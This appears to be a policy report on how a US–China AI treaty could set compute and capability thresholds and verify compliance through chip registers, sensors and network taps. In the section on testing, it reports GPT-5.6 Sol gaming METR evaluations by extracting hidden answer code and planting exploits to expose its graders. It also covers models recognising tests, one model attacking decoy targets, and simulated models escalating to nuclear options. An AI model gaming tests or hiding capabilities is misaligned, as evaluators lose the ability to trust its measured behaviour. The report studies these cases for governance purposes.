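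*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of about 6 each year. The paper combines scores from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. To measure how much extra compute raises a model's score, it compares models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, each family built with the same recipe. On average, multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) raised the score by 0.168. The best models improved by 0.297 a year beyond what their extra compute explained, which gives an annual factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

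This estimate depends heavily on which Llama family is used. The first two give annual gains of about 5 and 4, while Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range runs from no gain to 50. Ho and colleagues' central figure rose to 9 when they tracked the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones.

The MIRI post of December 2025 used a simpler method. For each level on a widely used index of AI performance, its author took the models that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model and drew a line through them. The compute required fell by a factor of 16 a year on the median line and by a factor of about 60 on a weighted average. Some of the lines rest on only two or three models, and the yearly factors for individual levels ranged from 2 to 30,000. The author forecast a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% chance that it would be between 2 and 200.

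A critic commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that the method was unreliable and that newer models may be better trained for the tests than for real work. The critic still predicted that the compute needed for one high score would fall about 13-fold within a year. The two sides were therefore closer than the headline figures suggest, and both thought 3× per year was too low.

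| Yearly gain in efficiency | Source | A tenfold cut lasts | After two years, 10^24 FLOP does the work of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The 2024 paper led by Ho | 25 months | 9 × 10^24 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues | 15 months | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 10 months | 2.6 × 10^26 |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 7 months | 3.6 × 10^27 |

Later estimates still vary widely. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, one of the researchers behind the estimate of 6 gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines four estimates to get about 2.5, but it focuses mainly on the compute needed to run models.

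The pace of algorithmic progress might also change under a treaty. Some of the measured gains come from training smaller models on the output of larger ones, and a ban on large training runs would stop the supply of better large models to learn from. Other gains may depend on the scale of training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) retrained older and newer designs and attributed 72% of the improvement to one change, the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. At 10^16 FLOP, a decade of progress may have brought only a 20-fold gain, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that earlier work had estimated at large scale. If that pattern holds, small unmonitored clusters benefit less than the table implies. But the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of MIRI's limit, so they are weak evidence for leaving a limit unchanged.

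A cautious negotiator might discard the estimate of 60 and plan for efficiency to grow by a factor of 3 to 16 each year. Those gains would offset a tenfold cut in computing power in ten months to two years. The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests still restricted the same explosive yield when it was ratified in 1990, sixteen years after it was signed, but a fixed limit on computing power would allow more capable AI each year.

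Lowering the limit as training becomes more efficient would bring it closer to ordinary users. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the threshold for MIRI's ban would have to fall from 10^24 to about 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP after two years. Sixteen undeclared H100s could do that much computation in 20 days. To make such a run take two years again, the treaty would have to control single chips. University groups and small companies would then need permission for routine work. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

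MIRI's draft would also slow the erosion by banning research on more efficient training. Scher and colleagues call this "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they see no alternative. They are most concerned about sudden jumps. The transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the older rate of threefold a year, and another such discovery could arrive with little warning. The ban would affect the thousands or tens of thousands of researchers with the relevant skills, and much of what they study also makes harmless software cheaper to run.

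### What training FLOP leave out

Even if algorithms did not improve, two models trained with the same amount of compute could differ greatly in what they can do. One reason is that they may use different amounts of compute when they run. A model can reason at length, or try a problem a hundred times and keep the best answer. *Beyond Training* suggests that a model that works this way may need only 10^24 FLOP of training to reach a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP in a model that answers in one pass.

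*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes combining training compute and the compute used to run a model into one measure, a weighted sum of their logarithms. With equal weights, a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train and uses 10^16 on an answer would rank equally with one that took 10^26 and uses 10^14. A limit based on this measure would be difficult to apply because the same model would fall above or below it depending on how long a customer let it work. A provider would have to meter its customers' use and cut off long jobs, including those of engineers and medical researchers.

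The formula undercounts the computation used in reinforcement learning after pre-training, which rewards a model's successful attempts at a task, because it includes only the tokens that the model learns from. If the model writes sixteen answers and learns from one, the writing takes 32 operations per parameter for each token it learns from, but the formula gives a total of only 6. An agreement would have to specify whether the discarded answers count.

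MIRI's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of older models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts ordinary fine-tuning, which adapts a model to a particular job, at less than 1% of the compute for pre-training. Fine-tuning a model that took 10^25 FLOP to pre-train would therefore take less than 10^23, so a hospital could still adapt it to medical records. Above 10^22 FLOP, however, the hospital would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors and would have to give them access to its data.

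Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one, can save far more compute. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for 3% of the compute. (Distillation also helps other countries catch up, which is a separate problem for an agreement.) An agreement could add the teacher's compute to the student's. A student trained with 10^23 FLOP would then count as a 10^26 FLOP model if its teacher was one, and so would most of the small, cheap models that companies distil for phones. MIRI's draft instead lets inspectors examine the training data and refuse techniques that are not on the approved list. This avoids restricting harmless students but requires somebody to judge each case. Neither approach would cover a student trained with less than 10^22 FLOP if nobody has to report it.

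A developer can also divide one large run into parts that each stay below the limit, either by training a model in stages or by spreading the work over several sites. Training in stages is easier to address, because a treaty could add up all the compute that goes into a model, as the EU and California already do. MIRI's draft addresses separate sites by counting chips that work together as one cluster, wherever they are. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) nevertheless estimates that training spread over many small sites could exceed the draft's limits despite its restrictions on hardware. Scher and colleagues mention stricter options, such as a limit of eight H100s or a register of every chip sold. Either would cover many laboratories and small firms that have never trained a large model.

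A small model can be dangerous in a single field. A model that designs proteins, for example, needs far less compute than a general assistant. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. A lower threshold mostly affects people developing drugs and vaccines. MIRI's draft might instead exempt medical technology, which would relax the rules in the same field. The technical body would then have to distinguish models that design medicines from models that design toxins, which it could not do from their FLOP counts.

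### Should a threshold trigger notice or a ban?

Any compute threshold will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. How much each error matters depends on what the agreement requires of runs above the threshold. Suppose 100 training runs a year exceed 10^25 FLOP and two of them produce dangerous models. If the agreement requires developers to give notice of these runs, at $200,000 per notice, the 98 unnecessary notices cost about $20 million. If it bans the runs instead, and each harmless model would have been worth $50 million, the ban costs $4.9 billion. Governments can therefore accept a low threshold when it only triggers notice, but companies and their customers will press for a high one when it triggers a ban.

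A low notice threshold also stays useful for longer. Suppose two states worry about what 10^25 FLOP can produce today but require notice from 10^23. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, it takes about 31 months before that capability can be produced below the threshold. Any fixed threshold still becomes less accurate over time. As budgets for large runs grow, more harmless models cross it, which is already happening in Europe. Better algorithms also allow some capable models to fall below it.

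Measurement errors also matter more under a ban. If one side can estimate its rival's runs only to within a factor of two, a permitted run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP may look like 1.8 × 10^25. Under a notice agreement, the side making the estimate can ask for a late declaration, but under a ban it has grounds to accuse its rival of cheating, as the United States did over Soviet nuclear tests that were probably legal.

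Only a ban prevents large training runs. Requiring notice gives the other side time to ask questions or prepare, which helps only if it can use that time. But a missed model is worse under a ban if the other side has given up its own large runs in return. Several of the treaty drafts combine the two, with a lower threshold for monitoring or licensing and a higher one for prohibition. A sequence of agreements could introduce them in that order, so that the parties could use the notices from the first few years to learn what models of each size can do before choosing a threshold for the ban.

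That would not satisfy critics who object to the measure itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who considers fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Her objection is stronger against a ban based on FLOP alone than against a rule like the EU's, under which regulators use the threshold to decide which models to look at first and the Commission can add a smaller model because of what it can do.

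## Can an agreement limit what AI systems are able to do?

The compute that goes into a model is only a rough guide to its skills, so states might prefer to limit dangerous skills directly. They would need a capability threshold, which is a level of performance in tests above which an agreement's duties apply. Some leading developers already use such thresholds to decide which safeguards their models need. Their tests can often prove that a model has a dangerous skill, but proving that it lacks one is much harder.

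### How would a capability threshold work?

The parties first have to name a harm. A cyber threshold might cover models that can break into well-protected computers without expert help. A biological threshold might cover models that help people with basic training produce a known pathogen.

Next they need tests that serve as a proxy for the harm. Cyber tests can closely resemble a real attack. Testers give a model real software with a security flaw, in a closed network, and ask it for an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to take control. A computer can then check whether the exploit works.

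Testers can't let volunteers make a biological weapon, so they measure earlier steps, such as planning. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The institute compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with a trial of this kind.

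The parties must then set a threshold score, which might be twice what people reach without help. If the unaided group averages 30 points out of 100 and the group with the model averages 57, the model is just below the threshold of 60. But with nine people in each group, and individual scores that typically vary by 15 points, the true gain could be between about 12 and 42 points. That range includes the 30-point gain needed to double the score, so the trial would not show whether the model had reached the threshold.

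They also have to choose who runs the tests and when. A test just before release may come after the developer has used the model internally for months. Finally, they have to decide what happens when a model crosses the threshold. The developer might only have to notify the other side, or it might have to stop training.

### Who decides that a model is dangerous?

OpenAI sorts its models by risk level under its *Preparedness Framework*. It does not release a model that reaches the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical level, it requires such safeguards during development too. A model reaches the Critical level for cyber security if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general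 goal.

In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level for its GPT-6 Astra model. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra the company's first Critical model. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits from known flaws. Because the model might have seen these flaws during training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws published more recently. In that test, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. Experts also had it attack a hardened web browser, and it produced an exploit that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.

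OpenAI based its conclusion on all this evidence together. The definition doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or how well protected they must be. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, but it did not treat the threshold as a ban. At first, it limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers.

Anthropic has one threshold, CB-1, for AI help with making known chemical and biological weapons, and another, CB-2, for help with making new ones. In its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 22, 2026), which reports on the model's tests, the company treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It found only modest differences from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and no improvement in several weaknesses that had kept Mythos below CB-2.

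Comparing a new model with one already tested saves work, but a treaty that relied on such comparisons would need a fixed reference model. If each new model were 5% more capable than the last and testers judged each difference too small to matter, the tenth new model would be 63% more capable than the one they originally examined.

Anthropic has also changed what CB-2 means. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the threshold used to cover models that could significantly help people trying to make new weapons. The revised version covers only models that can stand in for scarce, world-leading experts, which he considers strictly harder to reach. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed CB-2, though it might have under the older wording. A company may have good reasons to refine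 a definition as it learns more, but a state that changed a treaty's definition on its own would be rewriting the treaty.

Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has also put less weight on whether a model crosses a set threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the company's tests on Claude Mythos Preview. This may help a company make better decisions, but it gives another government less to check.

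| Judgement in September 2026 | Who made it | Could an outsider repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra is Critical for cyber security | OpenAI | Many of the exploit tests, with the same access to the model, but the overall judgement has no pass mark |
| Claude Opus 5.5 reaches CB-1 but not CB-2 | Anthropic | Only with access to the tests and to the earlier model |
| Claude Opus 5.5 has not caused a lasting doubling in the pace of Anthropic's development | Anthropic, with outside tests of related skills | In part, because the pace of work is internal information |

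In its summary, Anthropic cites outside testing for the judgement about its own research but not for the judgement about chemical and biological weapons. One outside tester was METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. METR had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days, used five tasks and received no payment (METR, 2026). It wrote the first draft of the published summary, which Anthropic could edit. METR did not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

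### Can two testers get the same result?

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR gives the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

In June 2026, METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to grade it. The result depended on how METR counted such attempts:

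| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

If an agreement applied to models with a time horizon above 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be below the limit when measured by the usual method and above it when measured by the other two. METR considers none of the figures robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and other scores supplied by OpenAI.

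How negotiators should treat cheating on a test also depends on what the threshold is for. Stealing the answers gives little evidence of whether a model can write good software, but breaking into the testing system is direct evidence of skill at breaking into systems. Negotiators would have to decide how to treat cheating for each test and agree on the instructions, since METR believes that the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

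Some tests contain wrong answers, so a model could lose points for answering correctly. In 2024, a group led by Aryo Gema rechecked MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, and found errors in 57% of the virology questions it examined.

A model can also pass or fail a small test by chance. Suppose an agreement set its pass mark at 10 out of 20 exploit tasks. A model that succeeds at 40% of such tasks on average would still reach the mark about 24% of the time, while one that succeeds at 60% would miss it about 13% of the time. With 200 tasks and the same 50% mark, the weaker model would pass less than 1% of the time. But each task requires a serious flaw that became public too recently to appear in the training data, and the supply of such flaws is limited.

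Tests also stop separating capable models from more capable ones once models get nearly everything right. Mowshowitz complains in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's tests of autonomous work have reached this point and that the company now relies on impressions. An agreement meant to last for years would therefore need a procedure for writing new tests, and its parties would have to decide again where to set the limit for each one.

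### Why is absence harder to show?

A working exploit proves that a model can produce one, and anyone with the same model and software can run it again. A model that fails to produce an exploit may still be able to if, for example, the instructions were poor, it lacked a tool it needed, or the testers stopped too early.

Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on an RNA design task, it gave the model a million tokens and two hours of tool use, while human participants had two to three hours. A million tokens from the related Claude Fable 5.1 cost about $50, which is less than a specialist earns in an hour, so a determined group could easily spend more than the testers did. Hickey adds that a rival's model may behave differently after further training on specialised data. A state that tests its own models under a treaty also has little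 reason to try hard at elicitation, because a low score exempts it from the treaty's duties.

Testers can also miss a capability if they make too few attempts. If a model fails n independent attempts at a task, they can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 3/n. After 100 failures, the rate could still be nearly 3%. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average would have a 90% chance of failing all 100. An attacker who ran it 5,000 times would have a 99% chance of getting at least one working exploit, and could find it with automated checks. In biology, checking each answer takes laboratory work, so a low success rate is more reassuring.

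Models may also recognise that they are being tested. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of an earlier model, Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic on that model's ability to tell tests from real use without saying so. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that such awareness is more common, and its models' hidden capabilities stronger, than the company believes.

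This makes a low score weaker evidence than it would be for a machine that behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching, though it does not show that models are hiding weapons skills. METR found the visible misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol partly reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported it. A future model that showed much less misbehaviour could worry METR more, since it might have learned to avoid detection.

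An agreement can deal with some of this uncertainty by deciding who has to prove what. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold, according to the entry on the model's *System card*. A treaty could also impose duties whenever a developer fails to show that a skill is absent. That would catch more dangerous models, but the duties would also fall on harmless ones. In August 2026, Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 block about 85% fewer biology requests to reduce false alarms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It continued to bar dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

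### Can rivals share a test without sharing the skill?

A good test of weapons-related skill contains information about weapons. The questions in a biological test can reveal which steps specialists find difficult, and the marking scheme contains the solutions. Cyber tests carry a similar danger. Astra found two previously unknown software flaws, and OpenAI set about reporting them to the people who maintain the software. If two rival states had run the test jointly, both governments would have learned of the flaws before anyone could fix them.

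If one side keeps its test questions secret, the other cannot tell how hard they are, and may suspect that its rival has written an easy test for the rival's own models. Exchanging the questions would let either side train a model to do well or badly on them.

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, accepts that in some areas testing for a skill is close to building it. He would weigh how much safety each exchange adds against how much capability it adds. If a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, even an adversary should probably have it. Where the details are too risky to share, he suggests discussing broader approaches to testing. He thinks each side can learn from such talks whether the other understands a danger, even if neither trusts the other's intentions. But knowing each other's general approach does not give two governments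 a common score on which to base a treaty.

States could go further without revealing their most sensitive knowledge. They could build cyber tests from flaws that software makers have already fixed, or use harmless biological tasks that require skills similar to those needed for dangerous ones. Each could also test its own models with secret questions and report only the method and results. The US National Nuclear Security Administration took a similar approach domestically when it gave Anthropic a list of warning signs in nuclear questions, from which the company built a filter without receiving classified weapons data. But Anthropic had to take the list on trust, which a rival state would not do.

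Public AI institutes have run joint testing exercises. In 2024, the institutes of the United States, Britain and Singapore tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. A larger group tested AI agents in 2025, including on cyber tasks, partly to see how test settings affect the results. The American and British institutes also tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI for biological and cyber skills before their release. These exercises show that institutes can agree on procedures, but they are weaker evidence that rivals could, since the countries involved were mostly allies and China did not belong to the institutes' network.

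The United States would also have to decide who represents it. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no single American institution is clearly responsible for testing models, and that China has a similar problem. A June 2026 US executive order began to set up classified cyber tests, but companies take part voluntarily.

### Red lines for conduct and for capability

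Many proposals for international rules take the form of red lines, things that no state should do or no AI system should be able to do. Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, signed one list in Beijing in March 2024. Some of its lines concern capability, such as the rule that no system should be able to carry out a seriously damaging cyber attack on its own. Another, that no system should take actions to unduly increase its own power, concerns conduct. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures called on governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. Their examples included both uses, such as giving AI control of nuclear weapons, and dangerous abilities, such as self-replication.

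GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) argues that the major powers are beginning to agree about the most catastrophic dangers. They could agree on a danger and still disagree about which test would show that a model has passed the limit. Astra, as OpenAI describes it, comes close to having the cyber ability that the Beijing list would forbid, but OpenAI considers it safe to release with safeguards and wants defenders to use it to repair software. Banning attacks rather than the capability itself would let defenders keep using it.

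A more capable model can also behave better than a less capable one. OpenAI placed tempting targets around a very hard cyber test to see whether models would attack them instead of solving the task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra, the more capable model, never did. A rule about what systems do therefore needs its own tests, which are especially vulnerable to models recognising that they are being tested.

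Military conduct raises the same difficulty. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes simulations in which five language models played national decision-makers. All of them escalated conflicts to some degree, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. A short test could easily miss such rare choices. A red line that requires a person to make the decision to launch does not depend on detecting them, and Hickey also proposes red lines for military competition. But outsiders would struggle to tell whether an officer really makes the launch decision or merely approves a model's recommendation.

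### Compute first, tests second

An agreement could reduce several of these problems by using training compute to select which models need testing, then using the test results to determine which duties apply. Developers know the compute in advance, so the parties could plan the tests before training ends. They could also test unfinished versions at fixed points during training, making it possible to stop a run once a model reached a forbidden level of capability.

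In the earlier example of 100 large training runs a year, two of which produced dangerous models, a ban cost $4.9 billion in lost harmless models. Suppose instead that every model is tested for $2 million, and that the tests catch 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flag 5% of the harmless ones. Testing would cost $200 million, and losing the five or so harmless models that failed would cost another $245 million. The total of $445 million would be far lower than the cost of a ban, but the tests would miss about one dangerous model every five years. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm such a model would do, and nobody has reliable figures for how often real tests miss a dangerous model.

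One objection to a compute threshold is that small specialised models may never reach it. Regulators could select some of these models for other reasons, as the European Commission already can. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would drop the threshold and require all models, including open-weight Chinese ones, to meet safety standards. American hosting companies would have to check that a foreign model had passed before offering it. This would cover more models but require many more tests, and China might regard American certification as a trade barrier.

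Another objection is that a test shows only what a model could do on the day it was tested. Its developer may later add tools, train it further or find better instructions. An agreement could require new tests after each major change, but the parties would have to define a major change, and a government could make one in secret.

Thresholds also influence what developers teach their models. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic chose not to train Claude Opus 5 on cyber tasks, which helped keep its skill at cyberattacks below that of Mythos 5. An agreement that encouraged this everywhere would reduce the number of dangerous models without banning large ones. Mowshowitz doubts that the approach will work for long, because models' general ability keeps improving. A state could also train a model without the forbidden skill, pass the test, and then add the skill using a small fraction of the original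 compute.

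## How could each side check that the other complies?

A state that has promised to declare every training run above 10^25 FLOP could describe a run falsely, train in secret on chips its rival knows about, or train at a site its rival doesn't know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, most of them at the American research institute RAND, sets out four checks for such violations. Inspectors must confirm that the declared work happened as described, that it followed the agreement's rules, that the known chips weren't used for any other large-scale work, and that the state has no large stock of hidden chips.

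A state that cheats carefully will choose the violation inspectors are least likely to catch. Suppose inspectors would catch 90% of false declarations and 80% of secret runs on known chips, but only 20% of hidden sites. A state that hides a site then has an 80% chance of escaping detection, and better checks on declarations would not reduce that chance.

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle carry out all four checks. The three technical layers are security features inside AI chips, devices that tap the network between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three layers, which depend on people, are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. States would combine several layers because each can fail for different reasons.

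The six layers are designed for work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. Three thousand of the chips in the running example would take a little over three months to reach the example's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so that threshold is near the bottom of the layers' intended range.

### Counting the chips

In the simplest system, each state lists its data centres and their chips in a register, and owners report every sale or move. Inspectors then visit the data centres and compare the chips' identification numbers with the register.

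Each side can check a random sample of the other's declared chips instead of every chip. Suppose a state has declared a million chips and secretly moved 10,000 of them, or 1%, elsewhere. Inspectors who look for 300 declared chips chosen at random have a 95% chance of discovering that at least one is missing. If the state moved only 1,000, inspectors need to look for about 3,000 to have the same chance.

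A host can also move chips out of a site after one count and bring them back before the next. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore proposes security cameras pointed at the chips and joint control of the entrances, modeled on the START missile treaty. Inspectors would learn how many chips a site holds and how it is laid out, but they would not see any code. The method uses existing technology and needs only the host's permission.

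New chips are fairly easy to add to a register, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to the data centre and then to its destruction. Older chips are harder to register, and Epoch AI's count left 4.5 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips without a known owner. Most of these are probably in ordinary commercial data centres, but they would be enough for 450 sites of 10,000 chips each. A state planning to cheat could also set chips aside before the register opened, so inspectors would need manufacturers' sales records from earlier years.

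Servers in known places could help to verify a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is less than 1,000 kilometres from the server. A chip can delay its reply to appear farther away than it is, but it can't reply faster than the signal travels. The chip signs each reply with a secret key to identify itself, so the method fails if someone extracts the key and installs it in another machine.

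*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this timing check as non-invasive and as new but possible with existing technology. The paper treats American export controls as a chance to test such methods before a treaty depends on them. It also considers more intrusive audits of how much computing power cloud companies supply to each customer. These audits would miss anyone who owns chips and does not rent them out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes this limitation for any system that works through intermediaries.

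### Ten thousand chips in a hidden building

A hidden site needs time as well as chips. Each chip in the running example sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so the time needed is

days = total FLOP / (number of chips × 4 × 10^14 × 86,400)

| Hidden chips | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Share of the 20.2 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 290 days | 8 years | 1 in 20,000 |
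| 5,000 | 58 days | 19 months | 1 in 4,000 |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 1 in 2,000 |
| 50,000 | 6 days | 58 days | 1 in 400 |

These times determine how often inspectors have to visit. Suppose a state borrows 10,000 chips from a declared site for 29 days. If inspectors count the chips there on one random day each year, they have an 8% chance of arriving while the chips are away. Twelve visits on random days raise the chance to 63%, and only continuous monitoring brings it close to certainty. If the state borrows 1,000 chips, it has to keep them away for 290 days, and a single random visit has a 79% chance of finding them missing.

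Inspectors thus have more time to detect a smaller theft, but they need more complete records to do so. The two states would have to account for all but one in 2,000 of the world's chips to rule out a secret training run that takes a month, and all but one in 20,000 to rule out one that takes most of a year. A hidden site can also be useful without a full training run, since a thousand chips could give an existing model another 10^24 FLOP of training in 29 days.

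Searching for data centres is less reliable than tracking the chips. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, 10,000 chips need 14 megawatts, and many factories use that much too. Satellite images can show construction, power lines and cooling equipment, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that they can distinguish an AI data centre from an ordinary one. They think a determined state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips, but that a search might find sites with more than 50,000.

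AMC Insights (2026), a publication of Uppsala University, proposes a global monitoring network that would combine power-grid data with records of chip exports and cloud use. Combining these sources would make data centres harder to hide, but a state that controls its own grid could falsify the power data or build underground or under water. Baker and colleagues point out that few companies know how to build underwater data centres, so a state that built one would have to trust those companies' employees to keep it secret.

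A state could also spread its hidden chips over many sites. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each do the same work as one with 100,000, at an extra cost of 30%. A government prepared to break a treaty could probably afford that. Inspectors may therefore learn little from the size of the largest hidden site, and they need to know how many chips are missing in total.

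### What did the declared chips do?

An accurate register shows where the chips are but not what they compute. Inspectors could measure a data centre's activity and check whether the declared work accounts for all of it. One version of this compute accounting converts each declared run into chip-hours:

chip-hours explained = declared FLOP / (peak FLOP per hour × share of peak achieved)

Suppose a developer declares a training run of 10^25 FLOP and says it kept 10,000 chips busy for 29 days, or 6.9 million chip-hours. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, the run would need all of those chip-hours. But if the developer's engineers had secretly reached 50%, it would need only 5.6 million. They could have used the remaining chip-hours for another 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and over four such runs they could fit in an undeclared run of 10^25 FLOP. If inspectors assumed 50% for everyone, an honest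 developer that had reached only 40% would be unable to account for a fifth of its chip-hours.

Sensors on the power supply could reduce the uncertainty, but they can't give an exact count of operations because power use also depends on the type of calculation, the chip's speed and the cooling. Some programs also repeat calculations to save memory, so chips may perform 1.5 × 10^25 operations for a run that counts as 10^25. Baker and colleagues accept that this method will leave a margin of error. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, a 10% margin could conceal the work of 10,000 chips, enough for an undeclared run of 10^25 FLOP every month.

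The sensors reveal little beyond when the chips are in use and how heavily. The inspected state would have to check that the sensors contain no hidden transmitter, and the inspecting state would have to check that nobody has tampered with them. The parties could agree on a simple public design, take apart a random sample of the sensors, and read the rest only on site.

A cheaper approach is to make large training runs impractical on some of the chips. To train one model on many groups of chips, a developer normally has to combine the groups' corrections to the weights after every step. The groups need to exchange almost nothing to answer users' questions, since each can work alone and send out only text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. Inspectors could check the cables and watch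 them on camera without seeing any code.

One set of corrections for a model with 400 billion parameters is about 800 gigabytes and takes 1.8 hours to send over a connection of one gigabit a second. If training takes a million steps, the transfers alone would take about 200 years. A group of 128 chips working alone would need more than six years to reach 10^25 FLOP. But researchers are learning to train with less communication. If the groups combined their corrections only once every 500 steps, the transfers would take about 150 days, and the limit would no longer rule out a secret run.

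Engineers have started to test these limits. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments on AI chips in which restricted connections separated training from ordinary use. In 2026, the engineering firm Amodo built a prototype that uses programmable network cards to limit the traffic of a single tray of chips. Neither result shows that the limits would hold against a government that redesigned its training methods to get around them.

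### Fingerprints of the traffic

Inspectors could learn more by recording the data that passes between chips. A connection between servers may carry 100 gigabytes a second, and direct connections between chips carry ten times as much or more. That is too much to record in full, so devices inside the data centre would have to record random samples. Someone would then have to work out from the samples whether the chips had run only the declared program. Baker and colleagues call this problem unsolved.

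*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a system that taps every cable connecting a cluster of chips to the outside world. A device computes a hash of the traffic, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the data. The operator keeps the data and the inspector receives the hashes, from which nobody can reconstruct it. The inspector can later pick a moment and ask to test what passed through the cable then. The operator can't substitute a harmless record, because its hash would not match.

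A dishonest operator might try to send information that the hash does not cover, for example by varying the timing of messages or hiding data in their address labels. The design includes a gateway that removes these hidden channels. It copies the traffic with passive optical splitters, which have no processor to reprogram. It also generates random numbers with a digital coin toss that neither side can rig. The paper, which appeared at a leading machine learning conference in 2026, does not cover undeclared chips. The fingerprints help to show what happened only at known sites, since a hidden site produces none to check.

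The equipment may be cheap. According to the Oxford summary of the paper, a demonstration device should cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note by Cankaya last updated in April 2026, puts the initial cost of taps at the boundary at less than 0.01% of the cost of the data centre, or under $100,000 for a $1 billion site. Taps inside the data centre would be harder and would probably have to be introduced in phases. These are the designers' own estimates and exclude the cost of defending the equipment against a hostile government.

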